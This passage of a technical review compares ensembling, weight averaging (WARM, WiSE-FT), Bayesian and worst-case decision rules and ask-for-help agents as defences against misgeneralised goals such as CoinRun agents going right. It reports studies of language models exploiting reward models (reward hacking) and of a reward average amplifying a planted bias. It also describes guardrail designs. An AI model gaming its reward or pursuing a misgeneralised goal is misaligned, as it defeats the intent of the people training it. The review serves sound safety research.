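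Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If two such classifiers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

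$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With one type of classifier, pairing classifiers across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared mistakes rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect is so small because two classifiers that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them even if their errors are independent. It may therefore be more useful to make each classifier more accurate than to make them more different.

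The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on scale, and it is more favourable to averaging. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they agreed 30% of the time at 220 million parameters and 26% at 3 billion. Averaging five such models raised the win rate by 3.6 points at the smallest size, 5.8 at the middle size and 4.7 at the largest. Larger reward models, up to 3 billion parameters, therefore still disagreed enough for averaging to help. Today's leading models are far larger, and pretraining one of them five times just to vary the seed would be very expensive.

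## Experiments with averaging weights instead of outputs

An ensemble of five reward models runs all five on every answer. Weight averaging merges them into one network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the five. It also gives more influence to features that the models share, which can move the merged model closer to the intended goal or further from it.

### When averaging weights works

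The average of two good networks is often useless. One reason is that the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x$$

The first unit has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the second has −1 for both. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function the network computes. But averaging the weights from before and after the swap makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

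Averaging two networks' weights works when every mixture $(1-\alpha)w_1+\alpha w_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, also has low loss, a property called linear mode connectivity. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) requires each mixture to be at least as accurate as the average of the two networks' accuracies, weighted by the same $\alpha$. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network usually meet this condition because the shared start keeps their weights close together, but networks trained from scratch usually don't, even with the same random starting weights, and their average may do little better than guessing.

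Starting from the same pretrained network limits how diverse the averaged models can be. The reward-model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues improved most when their members had different pretraining seeds, but models used for weight averaging can differ only in their fine-tuning and must share the same network design. If the pretrained network already relies on a fragile feature, its fine-tuned copies will probably all rely on it too.

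The same problem would arise with game-playing agents. CoinRun agents trained from separate seeds start from different weights, so averaging them would probably produce an agent that can't play well. One could instead train a single agent partway, then train several copies further and average those. But if the original had already learned to go right, the copies might well keep that goal, as Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from early training.

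The copies can still differ somewhat. Ramé and colleagues trained each copy on the data in a different order and varied the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). They also started copies from different points along one earlier fine-tuning run. Averaging can cancel more errors when the copies end up further apart, but if they drift too far, models on the straight line between their weights, including the average, perform badly.

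Weight averaging also lacks a theoretical guarantee that output averaging has when the members are trained jointly so that their combination fits the data. *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for output averaging with a convex loss, this training objective is convex in the distribution over models, so it has no bad local minima. For averages of low-rank adapters (small add-on matrices for fine-tuning large models), the objective generally isn't convex, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Existing proofs that a standard joint training method converges therefore cover only output averaging.

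### Shared features count four times

Lin and colleagues extend their model of fragile features to weight averaging in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. Each network has one layer that picks out features and another that turns them into scores, so a feature's influence is the product of its strengths in the two layers. Output averaging adds the two networks' products, while weight averaging adds the strengths within each layer first and then multiplies. Leaving out constant factors, a feature that both networks learned gets

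$$\text{outputs: }1\times1+1\times1=2,\qquad\text{weights: }(1+1)\times(1+1)=4$$

A feature that only one network learned gets 1 whether we average weights or outputs. The same should happen in a real two-layer network whose weights are still close to their pretrained values, where the two kinds of averaging differ mainly in a term that multiplies the change in one layer by the change in the other.

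As before, each network has $n_v$ invariant and $n_s$ fragile features, and each fragile feature takes a random value with probability $p$. If the networks share $m_v$ invariant and $m_s$ fragile features, the ratio that determines accuracy after weight averaging is

$$t_{\text{wa}}=\frac{2(n_v+m_v)+2(1-p)(n_s+m_s)}{\sqrt{2n_s+14m_s}}$$

Shared invariant features raise the numerator, while shared fragile features raise it a little but greatly increase the spread in the denominator. The table applies the formula to two networks with 5 invariant and 20 fragile features each, at $p=0.9$. One of these networks alone has a ratio of 1.57.

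| Shared invariant features, of 5 | Shared fragile features, of 20 | Averaging outputs | Averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.16 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.02 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 20 | 1.57 | 1.01 |

In the second row, weight averaging does better than output averaging, with 99.9% accuracy against 98.9% in a simulation by Lin and colleagues. In the last row, the networks agree only on fragile features, and their weight average does worse than either network alone. This row is the closest to CoinRun, where agents from every seed consistently went right.

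Ramé and colleagues calculate that, in the limit of many networks, a feature learned by a fraction $a$ of training runs has influence proportional to $a$ under output averaging and to $a^2$ under weight averaging. If 95% of runs learn an intended feature and 20% learn a fragile one, the intended feature has 4.75 times as much influence in an output average and about 23 times as much in a weight average. But weight averaging, like the majority votes among agents, amplifies whatever most runs learned, so the fragile feature gains the advantage if it is the more common one.

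Lin and colleagues conjecture that the features networks share are the invariant ones. They reason that images contain many fragile features, so each network learns a different selection of them, but only a few invariant features, which most networks find. They couldn't test this on their coloured digits, where they could have controlled the features, because they had no suitable pretrained network for that dataset.

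### Averaging a network with its own starting point

WiSE-FT, a method from 2022, averages the weights of a pretrained network with those of its fine-tuned version. Lin and colleagues studied it with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, which can classify photographs without further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet made it more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but less accurate on four of five shifted test sets. The averaged network was more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks on all five shifted sets. The last column shows BANG, a corrected version of WiSE-FT.

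| Test images | CLIP before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | BANG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Newly collected photographs | 61.9% | 70.9% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Artistic and other renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Photographs chosen to fool a standard network | 49.8% | 36.7% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Sketches | 48.2% | 46.3% | 53.9% | 54.8% |
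| Objects in clutter and odd poses | 53.0% | 49.6% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

To find the source of the gain, Lin and colleagues sorted the images by which of the three networks classified them correctly. The averaged network was right on many shifted images that both parents got wrong. This can happen when the parents' errors point to different wrong classes, as with the brown dog on grass. Heat maps of the image regions each network used also suggested that the parents relied on different features.

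Some of these corrections could be luck, since averaging weights changes a network's outputs somewhat unpredictably. Cases where both parents were right and the average was wrong give a rough measure of this effect. These errors made up about 0.5% of the images in each test set, and corrections were much more common, especially on shifted images.

On the renditions, the average's entire lead over the better parent comes from these corrections. On images that exactly one parent got right, the average did worse than the better parent, because the fine-tuned network was overconfident. On the photographs chosen to fool a standard network, the fine-tuned network was right 37% of the time, but its mean confidence was above 70%. A network can become more confident without changing its predictions if its weights grow. Multiplying both layers by $\sqrt5$ multiplies its scores by 5, so scores of $(2,1,1)$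 become $(10,5,5)$ and the probability of the first class rises from 58% to 99%. In an average, these larger scores outweigh the other parent's.

The small example from earlier, with two invariant and three fragile features per network and none shared, shows how much unequal confidence can increase the error. At $p=0.9$, the average of two equally confident networks is wrong 2.7% of the time. If one network's scores are slightly more than five times too large, that network determines the prediction except when its own top scores tie, and the same counting gives an error of 6.5%. That is still better than the 13.5% of a single network, but more than half of the average's errors now come from the imbalance.

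BANG makes the fine-tuned network less confident before averaging, using label smoothing and Mixup. Label smoothing trains the network towards, for example, 80% confidence in the right class instead of 100%, and Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. These methods also raise the fine-tuned network's own accuracy on the shifted sets from 53.8% to 56.6%, which could by itself explain why the averaged network improved. But dividing the ordinary fine-tuned network's weights by a constant before averaging worked nearly as well as BANG, which suggests that most of the improvement came from balancing the confidence of the networks being averaged.

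Lin and colleagues also compared weight and output averaging. Weight averaging did better on the shifted ImageNet sets, where both parent models should have learned the relevant invariant features. It had no advantage on photographs of scenes, cars, textures and food, for which fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches few relevant features. This fits the theory, though nobody measured which features the networks shared.

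WiSE-FT averages the weights of a model trained on images with text and a version of that model trained further on ImageNet labels. Because their training differed, there was good reason to expect the two models to make different mistakes, an advantage over averaging models from similar training runs.

### Averaging reward models

WARM (weight averaged reward models) applies the idea to language models. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several small reward models from one pretrained network to judge summaries of Reddit posts, then averaged their weights. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, supplied the preference labels in place of people.

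On pairs of summaries from new sources, weight and output averaging were about equally accurate. But when the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight average matched the flipped labels less often than the output average did, so it had memorized fewer of them. It was also more accurate on new summaries, though by less than about one percentage point. Ramé and colleagues explain this with the $a^2$ rule: each run memorizes wrong labels through its own accidental features, and weight averaging suppresses these while preserving the features that all runs learn.

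The flipped labels were random, however, and random errors are the easiest for averaging to remove. If the people or models who supply the labels consistently prefer long answers, every model being averaged can learn that preference. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would then probably keep it.

In reinforcement learning, the benefit was much larger. A language model trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A larger reward model, which the researchers used as a check, also scored the models trained with WARM higher. Those scores eventually fell as training continued, but later than with a single reward model. Averaging ten reward models delayed the fall further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four extra ones were less accurate.

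An output ensemble of two reward models did significantly worse than a weight average of two, and the language model began to exploit it early. Ramé and colleagues did not try a larger ensemble, to save computation. PaLM-L judged the comparisons that produced the 79.4% figure and had also supplied the training labels, so any odd preference it had would have counted as correct.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows an indirect comparison of WARM with other ensembles. It introduces EPPO, a training method that penalizes a change in the language model's last layer that tends to accompany reward hacking. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared EPPO with WARM and with the three ensemble rules of Coste and colleagues, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The table shows how often EPPO won, so a lower number means the other method did better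 against EPPO.

| Rival to EPPO | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean score | 64% | 66% | 57% | 52% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 48% | 63% | 45% | 56% |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 59% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
| WARM | 56% | 57% | 53% | 43% |

WARM did better than averaging the ensemble's scores on all four sets of prompts. Against each of the two cautious rules, it was ahead on two sets and behind on two. The gaps are often small, and two methods' results against a third may not predict how they would do against each other. A single network can't apply the cautious rules, because merging the weights leaves no separate scores to compare.

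### A bias that every reward model learned

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on a systematic error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in one of two ways, about equally often. One kind of answer was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality and did not favor the word itself. When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it chose the one without it 79.4% of the time.

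But the word was correlated with quality in the training data. In 41.2% of the preference pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did, so the word was a fragile feature that every reward model trained on these data could learn.

The researchers then gave each reward model 1,000 new pairs of answers that differed only in their mentions of AI. They also used each one to train the language model further and measured the share of its answers that mentioned AI, which started at 19%. For comparison, they included two other methods meant to resist reward hacking. InfoRM limits how much irrelevant information about an answer the reward model keeps, and RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected answer was written for a different prompt.

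| Reward model | Preferred the answer that mentions AI | Highest share of answers mentioning AI during training |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 76.9% | about 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | about 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

WARM had the strongest preference for the word, and the share of answers mentioning AI rose much faster with WARM than with InfoRM or RRM. We would expect this if averaging removes the differences between runs and keeps their common bias. If the difference between a reward model's two scores for a pair is roughly Gaussian across pairs, a preference rate of 76.9% means that the average difference is 0.74 standard deviations, and 96.8% means that it is 1.85. The single reward model's noise sometimes hid its bias, and less of that noise remained after averaging.

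The rise during training is harder to interpret than the test on matched pairs. Most of the language model's good answers mentioned AI, so even a perfect reward would have favoured such answers at first. Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models to pick the best of several answers. None of the four preferred the word in matched pairs, but the share of answers mentioning AI still grew. InfoRM and RRM also improved the answers less than WARM did. Models trained with them beat the original language model at most 64% and 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for WARM. Slower learning may therefore explain part of InfoRM and RRM's apparent resistance to the bias.

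Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the word, and they don't know whether such a strong link would arise in ordinary training. They also didn't test an output ensemble. If nearly every run learns the word as a feature, the $a^2$ rule predicts that an output ensemble would favour it less than WARM does, relative to features that only some runs learn.

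## Acting on a posterior over goals

An agent that is unsure of its goal can choose the action that is best given its uncertainty, rather than average the actions it would take under each candidate goal. These two uses of the same posterior can lead to different behaviour.

Let $\pi^*_R$ be the best policy for reward function $R$. Posterior averaging mixes these policies:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s)=\sum_R p(R\mid D)\,\pi^*_R(a\mid s)$$

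The alternative is to look for one policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}=\arg\max_\pi\sum_R p(R\mid D)\,J_R(\pi)$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ earns on average if $R$ is the right reward function. Maximizing the average of $J_R(\pi)$ over the posterior is the same as optimizing for the average of the reward functions, which is also what happens when a policy is trained on the plain mean of several reward models.

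Take the posterior from the PAC-Bayes example, with 98% on "reach the end" and 2% on "take the coin", and let success at either goal be worth 10. A coin floats a little off the agent's route. The averaged policy gives the moves towards the coin a probability of 2%, and a weighted vote never chooses them. For an agent that maximizes expected reward, the coin is worth $0.02\times10=0.2$. It takes the coin if the detour costs 0.1 but not if it costs 0.3. (A cost of 0.1 is roughly a 1% higher risk of dying before the end.)

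This hedging works only if the agent can satisfy both goals. If taking the coin ends the level, as it does in CoinRun, the agent must choose between an expected 0.2 for the coin and 9.8 for the end, so it ignores the coin. It would go for the coin only if that goal had more than half the posterior. Hedging also requires the intended goal to have a reasonable weight. At the million-to-one odds from the discussion of simplicity bias, the coin is worth 0.00001, and almost any detour loses more than that.

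The agent can do better if it sees its reward after training and expects to play many more levels. Taking the coin once, in a level where that ends the game, lowers its expected reward by 9.6 but reveals which goal is right. It can then expect to earn 10 instead of 9.8 on each later level, so the test raises total expected reward if more than 48 such levels follow.

### The best action may be second-best for every candidate

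*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) studies this kind of choice for agents that are unsure about their environment. In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it hasn't seen before. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy.

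If any one candidate for the right way to read the maps were true, reading them that way would work perfectly and looking through the windows would be second-best. Looking through the windows is therefore not the best strategy under any candidate, and averaging the best strategies for each candidate doesn't produce it either. An agent finds it only by taking its own uncertainty into account.

Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as hidden information. They imagine a game in which an environment is drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode, and the agent isn't told which one. If the prior is right, a policy's average reward in this game equals its expected reward in the real environment. The best policy generally has to remember what has happened so far in the episode, because this is evidence about which environment it is in.

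They illustrate this with a game in which the agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. An agent trained with a standard method repeated the same wrong guess for as long as the episode lasted. Suppose that the posterior gives one label 90% and another 10%. A policy without memory that guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average when $y$ is correct, so its expected number of wrong guesses is

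$$\sum_y\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

This is lowest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$, which here means guessing the labels 75% and 25% of the time.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier label | a tenth of the episode's length |
| Posterior average (90% and 10%) | 1 |
| Best policy without memory (75% and 25%) | 0.6 |
| Try the likelier label, then the other | 0.1 |

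The posterior average avoids getting stuck, but it makes ten times as many mistakes as simply not repeating a wrong guess.

The exact posterior over environments is out of reach for games with image input, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble method called LEEP. It trains four agents, each on a random sample of the training levels drawn with replacement, and penalizes each agent for differing from the combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any agent gives to each move and rescales these to sum to 1:

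$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i\pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

It acts decisively where the agents agree and more randomly where they don't.

They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels that includes CoinRun. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than a single agent in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, the single agent's test score fell during training to below that of random moves, while LEEP's did not decline this way. A plain mixture of separately trained agents also beat the single agent in Maze but did not match LEEP. These results support averaging more than the CoinRun results of Kenton and colleagues do, but both experiments tested how agents cope with too few training levels, not whether they pursue the wrong goal.

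### Exploring where the agents disagree

Random moves are an inefficient way to explore a maze, so in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a separate agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching places unlike those it had already visited in the episode. This skill carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. With 200 training levels of Maze, the explorer did only 1.7% worse on new levels than on training levels, while an agent trained on the game's own reward did 38.8% worse. The researchers suggest that an agent can memorize the one route that earns the reward in each training level, whereas exploration is more varied and so harder to memorize.

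Their method, ExpGen, combines the explorer with an ensemble of ten reward-seeking agents. At each step, it follows the ensemble's choice if enough of the ten agree. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, ideally until the player reaches a place where the ten agree again. The number is random because a fixed switching rule could trap the player in a loop where the explorer leads it away from a spot and the ensemble leads it back.

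ExpGen solved 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels after training on 200 levels of each. The table gives test scores out of 10 from the same experiments.

| Game | Single agent | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| CoinRun, coin in its usual place | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 |

In these experiments, LEEP beat the single agent in only 3 of the 16 games. It often scored poorly on its training levels too, so in some games it had probably failed to learn the task at all. ExpGen did better than LEEP in nearly every game, but worse than the single agent in Plunder and Leaper. No method did well in Dodgeball.

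ExpGen would probably not help when the coin moves. Suppose each of the ten agents moves right with probability 0.95 and the rule requires eight to agree. They will then agree on moving right about 99% of the time, so the explorer almost never takes over. Even if the explorer did take over, it might avoid the coin. Zisselman and colleagues found that explorers learn to avoid anything that ends the level, because a longer episode lets them visit more places. In Maze, the explorer visited every reachable square except the goal.

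Exploring can also be dangerous. Zisselman and colleagues note that in some settings one wrong action can be disastrous, and suggest using another ensemble to estimate which actions are safe to try. If an agent has access to a person who knows the task, it can ask them instead of exploring.

### Acting only on consensus

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove what an agent can guarantee by asking. Their agent learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and starts with a prior over possible demonstrator policies. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. For each action $a$, the agent then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives it:

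$$\pi_{\text{agent}}(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\text{kept}}\pi'(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a\pi_{\text{agent}}(a)$$

With the remaining probability $\theta$, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If one candidate assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two actions, and another assigns 0.5 to each, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If the candidates completely disagree, it always asks.

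Under this rule with $\alpha=0.0002$, an agent with the 98-to-2 posterior keeps both goals. In the original levels, both goals require the same moves, so the agent never asks. When the coin is somewhere else and the goals require different moves, both minimums are zero and the agent asks. One answer is enough to rule out the wrong goal. A goal with 2% of the weight can therefore block any move under this rule, whereas it would have almost no influence under averaging.

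For the guarantee, let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}$$

the agent never drops the true policy from the set it keeps. For $w=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.0002$, this is 99%. As long as the true policy stays in the set, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, it remains unlikely when the agent does. This holds even if the environment never resets, so the agent has no chance to practise and start again. It does require that the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

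The agent asks less and less often as it learns. The bound on the total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. Since $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$, the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/w$, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness.

The number of questions can be far lower than the bound. In a toy example, an agent learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 candidate policies and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. If all the candidates started with equal weight, the bound would be about $10^{50}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, and the agent asked a question in about 4% of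 those.

The main assumption, called realizability, is that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues say this is often unrealistic, because a computational model will never match a person exactly. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it. The designers also need a rough idea of $w$ to set $\alpha$ low enough, and the right value depends entirely on the prior.

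This assumption is harder to satisfy for neural networks. The proof uses a countable list of candidates, each with a fixed positive prior probability. In the continuous space of a network's weights, the intended goal's share of the posterior can keep shrinking as ordinary levels accumulate, so there may be no fixed $\alpha$ that is low enough.

No one can list the most probable settings of a large network either. The obvious substitute is to train $M$ networks from different seeds and ask for help when they disagree. If 2% of runs learn the intended goal, the chance that at least one of the $M$ networks does is $1-0.98^M$. This chance is 18% with 10 networks, and reaching 95% takes 149. If one run in a million learns the intended goal, reaching 95% takes about 3 million networks.

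### Does a Bayesian method add anything to an ensemble?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build similarly cautious AI systems. They would estimate the posterior probability that an action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Joar Skalse have disagreed about whether the Bayesian part of this plan is useful.

Greenblatt objects that a posterior is only as good as its prior. If the prior is the one implicit in neural networks, the posterior will contain many networks that rely on the same false correlation as an ordinarily trained network. He therefore expects its uncertainty to look much like an ensemble's. Someone with a better prior could penalize an ordinary network during training until it behaves the same way, without any Bayesian method.

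Skalse agrees that, with a network prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a very large ensemble. But he thinks an explicit method could have advantages. It might approximate the posterior with far fewer resources than a huge ensemble, or be easier to prove theorems about. It could make it easier to reason about very improbable events, such as someone carrying out a particular complex plan. The prior might also be easier to inspect and change. He calls all of this speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse. Greenblatt thinks only the last advantage matters much, and that it would come from interpretable models, which one could equally well put in an ensemble.

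Greenblatt is right that the prior is decisive, and the CoinRun results fit his argument. His expectation that the two methods would behave alike is less well supported. They behaved quite differently in the image experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, though the ensemble did better.

Skalse's point about improbable events is stronger when a small minority of hypotheses predicts harm. An ensemble of ten networks will usually miss a hypothesis with 2% of the posterior, while a method that computes each hypothesis's weight explicitly would include it. But a system that takes account of every improbable hypothesis may hardly ever act, since some hypothesis will predict harm from almost anything.

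Bengio's programme has grown since he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025. LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's current argument for safety. Their system, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, a network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. If a website says X, the data record "this source said X", and the Predictor estimates separately whether X is true. No training signal depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer, so training creates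 no direct incentive for answers that steer the world.

The system also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It gives no answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with staying silent. If the risk of harm is 0.1% when the system stays silent and 2% when it answers, answering raises the log-odds by 3, from −6.9 to −3.9. A threshold of 2 would block the answer, but a threshold of 4 would not.

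This design partly answers Greenblatt, because the posterior it aims for does not use a network's implicit prior. The candidates are causal models of the world, written in language, mathematics or code, and the prior favours those with shorter descriptions. It could still favour a simple but wrong explanation that the data don't rule out. Like Cohen and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one candidate is correct. The Predictor is a network that only approximates the target posterior.

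Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

Before training, the random starting weights define a distribution over Predictors. We can group these Predictors by training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which would rarely happen by chance. This argument seems less convincing if one simple rule can produce all those errors, since random networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones.

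The theorem also measures danger relative to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. If the data leave 98% of the posterior on a wrong explanation of what counts as harm, a perfect Predictor will also assign that explanation 98% probability.

### Worst-case rules

If the prior may be wrong, an agent can ignore the weights and choose the action with the best worst case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory in which an agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities.

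The researchers tested the infra-Bayesian agent, which uses a worst-case rule, in a game with two levers that give 1 point with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, but not safe ones, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points (about 1% per pull, judging by the reported losses). The researchers made 99% of worlds risky but gave a Bayesian agent a prior of only 1% for risky worlds. That agent suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior also had a rate of 4%, so the worst-case rule helped only because the first Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong.

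When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6 points relative to the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A loss of 39.6 points is the expected result of pulling the worse lever 99 times.

In the coin example, a worst-case rule makes the agent take the coin even if the detour reduces its reward by 0.3. The agent gets 9.7 under either goal if it takes the detour, but 0 if it skips the coin and the coin was the goal. If taking the coin ends the level, the agent gets 0 under one of the goals whichever it chooses, so it does best to choose at random with equal probability, which guarantees an expected reward of 5.

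The result depends heavily on which hypotheses are in the set. Add a level that nobody can win, in which the agent earns nothing whatever it does and still pays for the detour:

| Action | "Reach the end" | "Take the coin" | Level cannot be won | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the coin | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Take the coin (cost 0.3) | 9.7 | 9.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

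The worst-case rule now makes the agent skip the coin because of a hypothesis under which nothing it does can help. Regret is the gap between an action's payoff and the best available payoff under the same hypothesis. Minimizing the largest regret avoids this problem, and the agent takes the coin. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) prefers regret to worst-case payoff for a similar reason, which is that the worst-case rule can give trivial answers.

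The choice that minimizes maximum regret still depends on which goals are in the set. Another goal that fits the original training levels is "reach the end without touching a coin that is away from the wall". If the set includes that goal, the agent could lose 10 points by taking the coin, and skipping it becomes the choice with the smaller maximum regret.

An agent can also use a range of priors instead of discarding priors entirely. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes rules for choosing the action with the best worst case over a set of priors. These rules reduce to ordinary Bayesian choice when the set contains a single prior, and to the fully cautious rules above when it contains every possible prior. Suppose the designers trust only that "take the coin" has a weight between 2% and 30%, with "reach the end" as the only alternative. In the worst case, skipping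 the coin is worth 7 and the detour is worth 9.7, so the agent takes the coin. It would do so whenever the top of the range was above 3%.

None of these rules lets the agent learn which goal is right from levels where pursuing either goal earns the same reward. In the two-goal example with a detour penalty of 0.3, the agent that takes the coin still risks a regret of 0.3 after any number of such levels. *Learning Against Nature* proves a related result, that an observer who doesn't know how the data are generated has worst-case regret above zero even with infinite data.

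## Experiments that add information to separate the candidate goals

When two goals earn the same reward in every training level, distinguishing them requires information from outside those levels. Researchers have tried unlabelled examples of new situations, a few labels, an expert's advice, and reward from levels where the two goals would score differently. Some of these methods must first produce the candidate goals, because separately trained models may all have learned the same one.

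### Training models to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method for classifiers called DivDis, which adds unlabelled examples of the new situations. One network has several output layers, or heads, and each head $f_i$ makes its own prediction. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i,p)$$

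Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is a head's error on the labelled data. $I(f_i,f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the new examples, which is zero if knowing one prediction doesn't help to predict the other. The KL term keeps each head's overall mix of predicted labels, $p_i$, close to an expected mix $p$. Without it, a head could lower the mutual information by giving every new example the same label.

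Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and all four combinations of two colours and two shapes are equally common in the new examples. The mutual information between two heads is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if both follow colour, and zero if one follows colour and the other follows shape. Both pairs fit the training data, but DivDis favours the pair that uses both features. In a deep ensemble, each network minimizes only its own training error, so simplicity bias can make them all use colour, whatever their seeds.

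DivDis then uses a few labels to choose a head. These labels are for the new examples on which the heads differ most, so one label can be enough to choose between two heads, though most of the experiments used 16 labels. A person can sometimes choose a head without new labels by looking at which part of a training image each head relies on.

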